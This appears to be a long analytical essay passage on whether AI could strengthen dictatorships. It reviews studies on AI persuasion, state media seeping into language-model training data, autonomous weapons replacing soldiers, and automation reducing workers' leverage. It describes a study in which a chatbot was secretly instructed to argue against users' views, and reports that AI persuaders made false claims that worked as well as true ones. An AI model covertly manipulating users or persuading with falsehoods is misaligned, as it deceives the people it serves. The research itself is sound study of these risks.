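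Huang tested this with a survey of Chinese university students. Those with more exposure to the state's political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime could maintain order and less willing to take part in dissent. Students who paid more attention in class may have differed in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that the lessons caused the difference. In later experiments, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang found that crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest.

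On this theory, cheap AI propaganda could be a disadvantage. Propaganda shows a government's strength because a weak government could not afford it. If any government can flood the internet with posts for $45,000, doing so no longer shows strength. Forcing a million people to attend a rally would still show strength, because no software can fake their attendance.

Personal messages might restore the signal, since they could show each recipient how much the state knows about him. Such messages would be closer to threats than to persuasion, and they can fail. In January 2014, people with phones near the clashes in Kyiv received a text message saying they were registered as participants in a mass disturbance. The protests continued, and President Viktor Yanukovych fled a month later.

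### How persuasive AI is

In 2018 Dafoe could only guess how persuasive AI would become. By late 2026 experiments had provided good evidence, most of it about changing beliefs.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems were more persuasive than the humans, who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

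| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage over them disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that limit and about 12 with it. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

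AI also persuaded people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had any detectable effect. Neither kind of persuader affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

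All these participants had agreed to talk to someone who would try to persuade them. A government that wants to influence people quietly would have to do it while they were using a chatbot for something else, such as planning a holiday or fixing a spreadsheet. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test this and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed it to spend the next eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unaltered chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

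The covert campaign shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero on that question alone. On a broader scale that combined three questions, the covert campaign had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation. This effect was similar to that of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate, so advertising may be a weaker tool than Dafoe had in mind when he made the comparison.

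The chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Its brief mentions had little effect. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

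### Where the state controls the alternatives

These were free citizens, who could check a claim elsewhere or switch to another chatbot. A dictator could remove some of the obstacles that Velez and colleagues met by banning rival chatbots, so that annoyed users could not switch, and by making people discuss politics with the official one at school or at work. One of their side experiments suggests that compulsory discussion would help. They paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved about five times as much as in the covert campaign on basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A state could also repeat the conversations before the effect wore off.

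In other ways, a dictator's task is harder. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, but people who have lived under a ruler for 20 years know a lot about him from experience, including what they earn and whether their relatives have been arrested. They have also heard the case for him many times, so one more argument may add little. The researchers also measured persuasion by asking people what they thought. In a country where people hide their political views, a citizen who has just talked to the state's chatbot will say it convinced him whether or not it did, so the ruler won't know if it worked.

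Studies from China give a better idea of what a state can do when it controls most information. Chinese provinces introduced new politics textbooks in different years, which let Davide Cantoni and colleagues measure the books' effect in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Students who had studied the new books trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. So a state can change some beliefs, at least among the young.

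In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting past the censors. Access alone made little difference, because the students hardly used it to read political news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged them to visit foreign news sites, many kept reading afterwards, and their beliefs about the government changed substantially. Their earlier views had apparently depended more on a lack of other information than on the strength of the official arguments. If that is typical, a dictator may gain more from keeping rival sources out than from making his own chatbot more persuasive.

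### Would people discount the state's chatbot?

A natural objection to the belief route is that people don't trust a source they know belongs to the state, and the logic is sound. Suppose an independent adviser would praise a competent ruler 80% of the time and an incompetent one 20% of the time, while a state-run adviser would always praise the ruler. A citizen thinks there is a 50% chance that the ruler is competent, then hears the adviser's praise. If she is sure the adviser is independent, she should now be 80% confident that the ruler is competent. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the state runs the adviser, she should be 60% confident, and if she thinks there is a 90% chance, only about 52%.

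Real people seem to discount less than this. In the American experiment, users rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased than one that talked about autumn, yet it still moved opinion by 21 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims it had made. But none of these participants thought they were talking to a government that could jail them. Huang's findings on students suggest that people can hear a great deal from such a government without coming to like it.

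A ruler can avoid the problem if people don't recognise the source as his. Newspapers already help to hide the source to some extent. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* traces how quotations spread among Russian outlets. It estimates that when other outlets use a quotation after state-controlled media, they do so because the state media used it about 24% of the time. The figure was similar for Echo of Moscow, an independent radio station.

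Language models may hide the source more thoroughly. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had written or selected, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% shared such passages. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who removed official sites would miss most of them.

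To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave a small open model extra training on articles scripted by the state. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Outsiders cannot repeat this test on companies' commercial models, so the researchers asked those models the same questions in Chinese and English. For GPT-3.5, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75% of pairs. Across 37 other countries, several models tended to give answers more favourable to the regime in the local language than in English where the press was less free. The pattern also appeared in the later models they tested, including the newest available at publication.

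The sources that AI systems cite show the same pattern. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations to a country's own media when researchers asked in that country's language, but 6.0% when they asked in English.

Waight and colleagues call this laundering, because a reader sees what looks like a neutral summary with no sign of who wrote the original. They think the influence has been unintentional so far, but that governments now have a reason to seek it. Their studies measured what models write but not whether readers come to like the regime. The American experiment gives some reason to doubt that a slight slant changes many minds, though someone who asks directly about a ruler will get more than a passing mention.

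A government can order companies in its own country to control what their models say. China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. *DeepSeek for healthcare* gives an example of the result. When asked about the Chinese government's past failings in public health, the Chinese model DeepSeek answered that it was important to focus on "positive achievements and continuous improvements". This is the message of competence that Guriev and Treisman describe, now delivered by a model that people also use for help with homework and health questions.

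Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions gains some of this power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A dictator who relied on a chatbot for his popularity would therefore have to trust the people who run it, much as he has to trust whoever operates the lie detector. Those people, and the ministers who approved the chatbot's script, would also be among the hardest to fool with it. His popularity might still protect him from them, since plotters who remove a well-liked ruler then have to face his supporters.

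## Could a ruler do without soldiers and police?

If the police miss the organisers and propaganda fails to keep people at home, a ruler needs armed men to clear the streets, and sometimes they refuse. In his paragraph on repression, Dafoe argued that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress "without requiring the consent of military officers or personnel". The need for that consent had been one check on leaders in the past. This is his clearest causal claim about dictatorship, because he said which check would disappear, what would remove it and who would benefit.

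He had described the check a little differently in the podcast three months earlier, when he told Wiblin and Harris that citizens might lose the "protection of human decency" if autonomous weapons had a chain of command that did not run through a human. Consent is broader than decency, since a soldier may hold his fire because he is horrified, but he may also think the ruler is finished, fear a trial later, or wait to see what his commander does. A machine would have none of these motives, but the people who program, guard and repair it would still have most of them.

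### Leipzig, Beijing and Cairo

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Around 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting for them, though some militiamen had refused to turn up. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask what to do. Krenz said he would call back. The crowd kept coming, so Hackenberg held his men back on his own authority, and Krenz approved this only afterwards. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened a month after the march.

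Autonomous weapons are little help to a ruler who is unwilling to use them. Most of the men in Leipzig never had to choose whether to shoot, and a force of machines controlled directly from Berlin might not have fired either, because nobody in Berlin gave the order.

In Beijing that spring, the leaders did give the order. On 18 May the army ordered Major General Xu Qinxian to lead troops of the 38th Group Army, one of China's best units, into the city to enforce martial law. He refused, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Crowds blocked the first convoys and pleaded with the soldiers, who withdrew. Two weeks later the army returned with perhaps 200,000 men from many parts of the country. On the night of 3 June they shot their way to Tiananmen Square, and soldiers of the 38th, under other officers, were among the first to open fire. Estimates of the dead range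 from a few hundred to several thousand.

The refusals in Beijing delayed the leaders by about two weeks. Machines unaffected by pleading might have prevented the delay, but the party kept power without such machines.

Egypt's generals declined to shoot civilians for President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, though they were evidently able to, given what happened in 2013. On 28 January 2011 protesters overwhelmed the police, and Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later the army announced that it would not use force against the people, and on 11 February Mubarak resigned and the generals took over. In August 2013, after the army had removed the elected president who followed, police and soldiers killed more than 800 of that president's supporters in a single day.

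Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, offers an explanation that fits this well. An army can betray a ruler by seizing power or by standing aside while others overthrow him. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to save the ruler. A competent army will reliably fight for him only against a radical movement that threatens everyone at the top. In 2011 the crowds in Cairo wanted Mubarak gone, and many cheered the soldiers. In 2013 the generals had just deposed the president of the movement they faced, and they could expect revenge if it returned to power.

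Dafoe's historical premise is therefore sound, but the protection it describes is unreliable. It depends at least as much on whether officers expect to do well under the next government as on their decency. Rulers have also long used men with no ties to the crowd as a crude substitute for soldiers who might refuse. China's leaders brought in troops from distant provinces, and Iran's government reportedly used foreign militias in January 2026.

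It is hard to say how often the possibility that troops will refuse orders has restrained rulers, because a ruler who expects refusal may never give the order. He may instead offer concessions or leave the country. A count of mutinies would miss these cases, so it would understate the check on rulers that autonomous weapons might remove.

### The guardianship dilemma

Soldiers who are willing to shoot may also turn on the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Insiders have removed most of the dictators who fell by force, so a ruler might want to replace soldiers with machines even more because soldiers could overthrow him than because they might refuse to shoot.

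In *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens describes how the dilemma forces a ruler to choose between two designs for his security forces. A ruler who mainly fears a coup splits his forces into rival bodies and recruits them from a narrow group he trusts. A ruler who mainly fears the public wants a single organisation that recruits widely, because it gathers better intelligence. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had at least seven security bodies and no authority to coordinate them, while East Germany had a single organisation, the Stasi.

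Greitens argues that this choice also affects how many people die. Agents of fragmented, narrowly recruited forces have reasons to escalate violence, and they know too little about the population to pick out individual opponents. A unified force that recruits widely relies more on surveillance and early arrests. By her figures, military rule killed about 18 people a year in Brazil but 1,280 a year in Argentina.

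If a ruler had machines that would never turn against him, he could build one strong force against the public without fearing that it would depose him. Autonomous weapons would then be more valuable to him than Dafoe suggested, because they would remove a constraint on the whole security apparatus as well as the risk that soldiers or police would refuse orders during a protest. By Greitens's reasoning, such a regime might also kill fewer people while controlling more of them. But the wide recruitment she describes gives a secret police its knowledge of local life. An army of drones would not supply that knowledge, so the ruler would have to get it from sensors, phones and informers.

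McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the dilemma is less severe than it looks. Officers who overthrow a government must then defeat its enemies themselves, so a stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive. A ruler facing a dangerous enemy would therefore have less need of machines to keep his generals loyal than he would after defeating it.

Rulers can also secure loyalty by sharing power. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, note that regimes founded in rebellion are usually extremely durable, and they attribute this to credible bargains between the leader and the commanders who fought beside him. China's Communist Party won power in a civil war, and Deng Xiaoping's service as a political commissar in that war probably helped him get his orders obeyed in 1989. Under such bargains, the commanders keep a say in how the regime is run.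 A ruler with an obedient machine army would not have to give them one, so this is one way power could shift towards leaders in particular, as Dafoe predicted in his entry on robust totalitarianism.

A separate machine force would be a new kind of presidential guard, and the generals would know it was coming. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* summarises the political scientist Erica De Bruin's finding that coups succeed less often against rulers who balance the army with guards, militarised police and other forces outside its command. De Bruin also found that creating such a force can provoke a coup attempt, because officers resent losing resources and status. Officers who expected machines to replace them entirely would have a much stronger reason to attempt a coup, and they would have to do it before the machines were ready. The ruler could therefore face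 the greatest danger of his reign while he was building the machine force.

### What replacement would require

A ruler would need a lot of machines to replace everyone who now works for him. Greitens calculated how many people different regimes employed for internal security:

| Regime | People per member of the security staff |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 124 |
| East Germany | 166 |
| Philippines under Marcos | 1,120 |
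| Nazi Germany (Gestapo, about 1940) | 2,000 |
| Soviet Union | 5,830 |
| Chad under Habré | 10,000 |

These figures leave out informers. Including them would bring East Germany's ratio to one in 67 and North Korea's to one in 40. Without informers, the East German ratio would mean about 300,000 officers in a country of 50 million people, and the Soviet ratio about 8,600. Many of these people listened, read and filed, work that software can increasingly do. Others did work that an armed drone can't do: they searched flats, manned checkpoints, guarded prisoners and pushed people into vans.

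A ruler may not need to replace all his soldiers and police with machines. Few policemen refuse to man a checkpoint. They are most likely to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, so he could keep human police for everything else and hold a much smaller number of machines in reserve. The machines might also make the humans more likely to obey. A soldier who refuses to shoot today may save the people in front of him, but if drones would kill them anyway, he would ruin himself without saving anyone.

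The machines would also need a chain of command that the army can't interrupt. If military signallers carry the ruler's orders and military bases hold the drones, the generals can stop a crackdown as easily as before. The ruler would need separate communications and separate depots with their own guards, many of whom would be human.

The machines would also need maintenance. Suppose a ruler wants 8,000 working machines in one city, about the number of men who waited in Leipzig. If 60% of his machines are fit for use at any time, he has to own about 13,300, and if one technician can look after ten machines, he needs about 1,330 technicians. These numbers are invented, but any such force would depend on many skilled people who could refuse to work.

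Their veto would work slowly, though. If the technicians leave in the morning, the machines they charged the night before can still fly that evening. Foreign suppliers have a similar veto. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped selling Iran parts for its F-14 fighters, but Iran kept some flying for decades with smuggled and home-made parts. A supplier who can switch off the software remotely has a much faster veto, so a dictator who imports his machines would be taking a considerable risk.

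### Who could still refuse

Someone also has to pass on the order. Suppose that any one of 20 operators can block it, and that each independently refuses with a probability of 10%. The probability that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the ruler needs only one operator, the probability of compliance rises to 90%, though that operator can still block the order.

This calculation assumes that the operators decide independently. If they share an office, watch the same pictures and talk to one another, they will tend to make the same decision. In the extreme case, all 20 comply or all 20 refuse, and the chance of compliance is 90%, the same as with one operator. So a ruler gains most from cutting the number of operators when they would decide independently.

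Unlike these operators, a private can't block an order by himself. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 10% chance of refusing, and again decide independently, about 100 refuse and 900 shoot. Troops stop a crackdown when refusal spreads, since each man who lowers his rifle makes it safer for the next to do so, much as each protester makes it safer for others to join. One person at a bottleneck can also stop it by holding back, as Hackenberg did. Replacing soldiers with machines would prevent refusal from spreading through the ranks, but the bottlenecks would remain.

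A ruler can choose the people at the bottlenecks carefully. He cannot know every soldier in an army of 200,000, but he can give the controls to a brother or a son, pay him a fortune and have him watched. The probability that this person refuses an order might then fall well below 10%.

The difficulty is that whoever can fire the machines at a crowd can also fire them at the palace. A ruler could guard against this by requiring several operators to agree before the machines will fire at anything, as some countries do with nuclear weapons. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of refusing to shoot protesters and a 5% chance of being willing to join a plot:

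| Operators who must all agree | Chance that they fire on protesters when ordered | Chance that they are all willing to turn on the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.00003% |
| 20 | 12% | practically zero |

Adding operators makes the ruler safer from a coup but less sure that they would carry out a massacre if he ordered one. This is the guardianship dilemma again, now among a handful of people. On these numbers, two or three operators would be a good choice for him. However, the last column understates the risk of a coup, because plotters recruit one another and so do not decide independently.

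Even if a ruler removed the machines' operators and gave every order himself, he would still have to sleep and might fall ill. The system would also need a way to recognise him, which the engineers who maintain it could alter. Someone else would have to be able to take over the machines when he died, and the people near him would want to know who that was.

### Would the machines obey?

All this assumes that the machines obey. Dafoe made the same assumption when he wrote about dictators and gave no argument for it. Yet a few pages earlier, in his section on AI safety, he had treated obedience as an open research problem. He listed properties that researchers would want advanced systems to have, including reliability and security (behaving as intended even under attack) and corrigibility (letting a human overseer correct a system whose designers specified its goals imperfectly). A dictator's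 machine army would need both. Dafoe also set out a range of views on how hard it is to build safe advanced AI, from "easy" to "hard or near impossible", and ended the list with "we don't know".

The problem hardly arises for simple weapons. A drone that flies to a square and fires at anything warm doesn't need to understand what its owner wants. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones or to judge when force is necessary, and that using them would be unlawful partly for that reason. A ruler who wants the square emptied may not care about telling protesters apart, but he probably does care if the drones kill his own policemen or if the killings set off much larger protests the next day. To avoid that, he needs machines with better judgement, and the more they decide for themselves, the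 more it matters whether they share his aims.

The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people by threatening them and appealing to loyalty, honour and sacrifice. Neither works on software, because a court can't imprison it and it can only simulate devotion. Veitch writes that "machine loyalty" will "be no loyalty at all". He adds that AI agents can copy themselves, move across borders and develop in unpredictable ways, and that hackers can attack a state's systems from anywhere.

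Veitch is right about punishment, but the argument from loyalty is weaker. Rulers need threats and rewards because soldiers have families, ambitions and consciences. A machine without any of these needs neither, and it can follow a target list without being loyal to the Party. Human loyalty is also unreliable, as Mubarak discovered. Veitch's conclusion follows only if the machines have goals of their own or behave too erratically for a ruler to rely on them. That might be true of very capable AI agents, but it is much less likely to be true of a simple drone.

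His point about hacking is stronger. Soldiers usually desert a few at a time, so a ruler has some warning and can replace them. Machines that run the same software share its weaknesses. A plotter who steals the key that authorises software updates, or an engineer who leaves a hidden back door, might gain control of all 8,000 at once. Machines could therefore make betrayal rarer, but each betrayal could involve far more of the force.

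Making the machines more obedient would not remove this danger, because they would obey whoever holds the controls. A colonel who receives an odd order from someone he does not know may call the president to check, whereas a drone checks only that the order carries a valid code. The more reliably the machines follow valid orders, the more a conspirator gains by obtaining the codes, and he no longer has to persuade any troops to join him.

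Opponents can jam a drone that depends on a radio link. Engineers can avoid this by letting the drone finish its attack without the link, as they have done in Ukraine, but then nobody can call it back. That is a serious drawback for a ruler who sends machines into his own capital.

### Weapons and police robots in 2026

Weapons with some autonomy have existed for decades. Human Rights Watch cites Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which shoot down incoming missiles, and drones that circle until they find a target. These systems have operated within limits on what they attack, where and for how long. Weapons that seek out and attack people are newer. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but they had not been widely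 deployed by November 2026.

Police have used armed robots mainly by remote control. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot steered by an officer. Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. San Francisco's board of supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed itself a week later after a public outcry. Human Rights Watch considers it already clear that autonomous weapons will spread from the battlefield to law enforcement.

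Remote control gives a ruler part of what Dafoe feared. The operator can sit hundreds of kilometres away, where the crowd can't plead with him or throw stones at him. But if each drone needs its own pilot, 1,000 drones need 1,000 people who are willing to fire. With autonomous drones, one commander could direct them all.

No dictator had replaced soldiers with these weapons by late 2026, so Dafoe's mechanism, unlike his claim about surveillance, has not yet been tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from wars. But soldiers are mostly willing to shoot enemies in a war, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a government sends machines against its own people.

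### International rules

No treaty specifically bans or regulates autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. ABC News reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at a conference in Geneva that November. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules.

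Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any country can block them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries that support a binding treaty, but the states best able to build the weapons want more freedom to develop them.

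A treaty from these talks might do little about Dafoe's dictator. Human Rights Watch notes that governments at the convention have concentrated on armed conflict and the laws of war, which normally don't cover a crackdown on protesters. Separate UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch prepared the briefing *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), also concerned military uses. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing as well and bans autonomous weapons that target people. A dictator in danger of losing power would probably break such a treaty, but it could still make the weapons harder for him to buy, especially if the main manufacturers signed it.

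Human rights law applies to the police in peacetime. UN principles from 1990 allow officers to use firearms only against grave threats such as imminent death or serious injury. Dictators routinely ignore these limits, but their enforcers can't be sure that the next government will ignore them too. After reunification, German courts convicted former East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape. The fear of such a trial gives an officer a selfish reason to refuse an order to shoot. Human Rights Watch warns that courts would find it hard to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine he could not understand. If operators come to believe this, the few people a ruler still needs will have less reason to refuse his orders.

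## Could a ruler do without workers?

Workers, like soldiers, can refuse a ruler. Miners, dockers and clerks can stop work, and a state that depends on their output and taxes has a reason to keep them fairly content. If machines did the work, that reason might disappear, and a ruler could ignore most of the population. Dafoe did not make this argument in his agenda, although readers often think he did.

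### What Dafoe predicted

In section 4.2, on inequality, job displacement and redistribution, Dafoe wrote that he thought AI was very likely to increase inequality. Digital products cost almost nothing to copy, which favours a few dominant sellers, and AI lets firms digitise many more products. AI would also displace middle-class jobs, and the replacement jobs tended to pay less. Labour's share of income was already falling, and he expected it to "become ever smaller" with human-level AI. Capital is distributed more unequally than the ability to work, so a larger share for capital means more inequality.

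The labour share of income has fallen, but gradually. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) reports that the American share dropped from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% from the mid-1980s onwards. Across 59 countries, the labour share fell by five percentage points between 1975 and 2013.

Dafoe mostly expected the political trouble to come from angry workers. He thought the public would increasingly demand a share of the wealth of near-monopolies such as Google and Amazon. In a footnote, he suggested that AI could put enough people out of work to cause a political and economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. He also worried that countries would compete for capital by cutting taxes and welfare. He came closest to the argument about unneeded workers at the opening of section 4, where he suggested that power might shift to those with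 "the capital and authority" to deploy powerful AI. He also listed control of wealth among the factors that shape government. But he never explained why losing a job would reduce a citizen's political influence.

At almost the same time, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that people who lose their economic value might lose their political power too. He wrote that it is "much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation." He thought the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutionaries had been vital to their economies but had no say in government, whereas many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump could still vote but feared that the economy no longer needed them.

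Ben Garfinkel, who had written with Dafoe on other subjects, developed the argument in 2021 and thanked Dafoe for conversations about AI's political impact. Dafoe may therefore have had the idea in mind, but the agenda doesn't contain it.

### What workers can withhold

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues write that states have needed labour, taxes and military service from their citizens. Even citizens without a vote can therefore bargain, because they can strike, evade taxes, dodge the draft or emigrate. The paper suggests that this dependence on citizens may do even more than elections to make states responsive.

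Suppose 90% of a country's output depends on its workers, and all of them strike for a month. The country loses 7.5% of a year's output. If meeting their demands would cost the ruler and his allies 3% of a year's output, he is better off giving in. If only 10% of output depends on workers, the same strike costs about 0.8%, so he can wait. To do as much damage as before, the strikers would have to stay out for nine months without pay.

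The labour share is a poor guide to this leverage. American workers receive well under two thirds of national income, yet if they all stopped working, almost all production would stop. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out that a falling share need not mean lower pay. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60% to 40%, total wages rise from 60 to 80. Dafoe's forecast could therefore come true without reducing workers' ability to shut the country down.

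A small group could also keep its leverage after everyone else had lost theirs. In the autumn of 1978 about 37,000 Iranian oil workers, well under 1% of the labour force, went on strike. Production fell from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and the Shah fled in January. In an automated economy, the people who run the power grid or repair the data centres might have similar leverage. But a ruler can afford to pay a small group very well. If 1% of workers earn average wages, doubling their pay adds only about 1% to the wage bill. They may then have little reason to strike on behalf of anyone else.

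Automation would also reduce the economic loss from mass repression. A government that jails a tenth of its workforce loses a good deal of output, unless it makes the prisoners work, as Stalin did. If machines produced everything, it would lose almost no output.

Still, rulers have often oppressed people whose work they needed. Being needed helps people only if they can act together and survive the ruler's response. Medieval lords depended on peasants for nearly everything and gave them no vote. After the Black Death made labour scarce, peasants in England gained higher wages and serfdom declined, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. Stalin's Soviet Union also oppressed its workers, even though it badly needed labour.

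Poland's workers helped bring down their government by striking, though it took most of a decade. Strikes in August 1980 forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about 10 million members. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and banned the union. After new strikes in 1988, it negotiated with Solidarity, and it lost power the next year. The Soviet Union's unwillingness to intervene also mattered.

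### Why elites share power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a theory of why elites agreed to democracy. In the simplest version of their model, the rich receive a share *θ* of national income, and a revolution would destroy a share *μ* of it. The poor divide 1 − *θ* if they don't revolt and 1 − *μ* if they revolt successfully, so they gain from revolting when *θ* is greater than *μ*. If the rich receive 40% of national income and a revolution would destroy half of all income, the poor are better off not revolting.

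When people would gain from a revolution, the elite can use force, promise higher spending or share power. But the elite can break a promise of spending once the crowd goes home. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable because the vote is harder to take back. Earl Grey, the prime minister who expanded the British electorate in 1832, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

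In this model, automation raises the share of income that goes to owners, which gives everyone else more reason to revolt. But it also makes democracy more expensive for the owners, who have more to lose to taxation, and it may make force cheaper. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability *q* and leaves the rebels with nothing if it fails. Revolting is then worthwhile on average when *q*(1 − *μ*) is greater than 1 − *θ*. If the rich receive 90% of income and a revolution would destroy half of all income, the chance of success must be above 20%, so a machine army that cut it to 5% would remove the threat.

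The argument about workers depends heavily on the argument about soldiers. A ruler who automated the factories but kept a human army would face a poorer and angrier public, and his only protection would be troops who might refuse to shoot.

### Is democracy a fad?

The fullest early statement of the argument is Garfinkel's blog essay *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), which begins with a base rate. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until democracy began to spread about 200 years ago. Trends of that length often reverse. Some Greek cities came close to real democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it. European witch-hunting took off in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

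He then used Acemoglu and Robinson's framework to explain why democracy had spread with industry. Landlords in a farming society have much to fear from voters, because peasants can divide an estate among themselves and its owner can't move it abroad. A car factory is hard to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefit from public schools, since they need educated workers. Meanwhile, refusing democracy became more dangerous for elites because people lived close together in cities, mass armies gave them weapons and training, and unrest in one place could disrupt a long supply chain.

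Complete automation would undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would no longer put pressure on a ruler, and machines might suppress protests. Voters living on welfare would probably demand more redistribution, since great wealth would no longer seem connected to merit and taking it would disrupt production less. The rich would no longer profit from educating these voters. Garfinkel compared the present to a small valley between industrialisation and automation, where democracy can grow for a while.

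He gave an 80% chance that a substantially smaller portion of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than today, provided at least a million people still exist then and still largely govern themselves. After hearing objections, he lowered this to 65%, which he called "mostly made-up".

Garfinkel raised several doubts about his own argument. He said he had not read much about democracy. Industrialisation can't explain why India is a democracy and China a dictatorship. Partial automation often increases demand for the jobs that remain, so the argument applies only when machines can do nearly everything. Soon after that point, the world may become too strange for any such analysis. Automation might also protect democracy, for instance by making vote counts harder to tamper with, though it could entrench a dictatorship in the same way.

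The base rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on which societies one counts. Some readers pointed out that hunter-gatherer bands, in which people lived for most of human history, often made decisions together. If one counts only rich industrial states, democracy is the norm. The dictators of the past 5,000 years also mostly needed their subjects' labour, so their record doesn't show what happens when rulers stop needing it.

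Garfinkel was also predicting less democracy, a much milder outcome than totalitarianism. He wrote that he did not necessarily expect a dystopia, and that people in Hanoi, for example, do not generally feel they are living through a catastrophe.

### How automation might affect rich and poor countries

Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, was more hopeful about rich democracies. In his account, people accept elections when losing would do them little harm. Losing does less harm when incomes are high and fairly equal, and when owners can move their wealth out of a hostile government's reach. He expected AI to favour democracy by making rich countries richer and capital more mobile, but also to make those countries more unequal.

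He considered two cases. In "quasi-automation", machines replace everyone except highly skilled workers, and education can limit the damage if enough people can acquire those skills. In "full automation", even the highly educated lose out, and all income from production goes to the owners of capital. He thought quasi-automation was more likely. In either case, AI companies that employ few people may see little reason to support public spending on schools and health.

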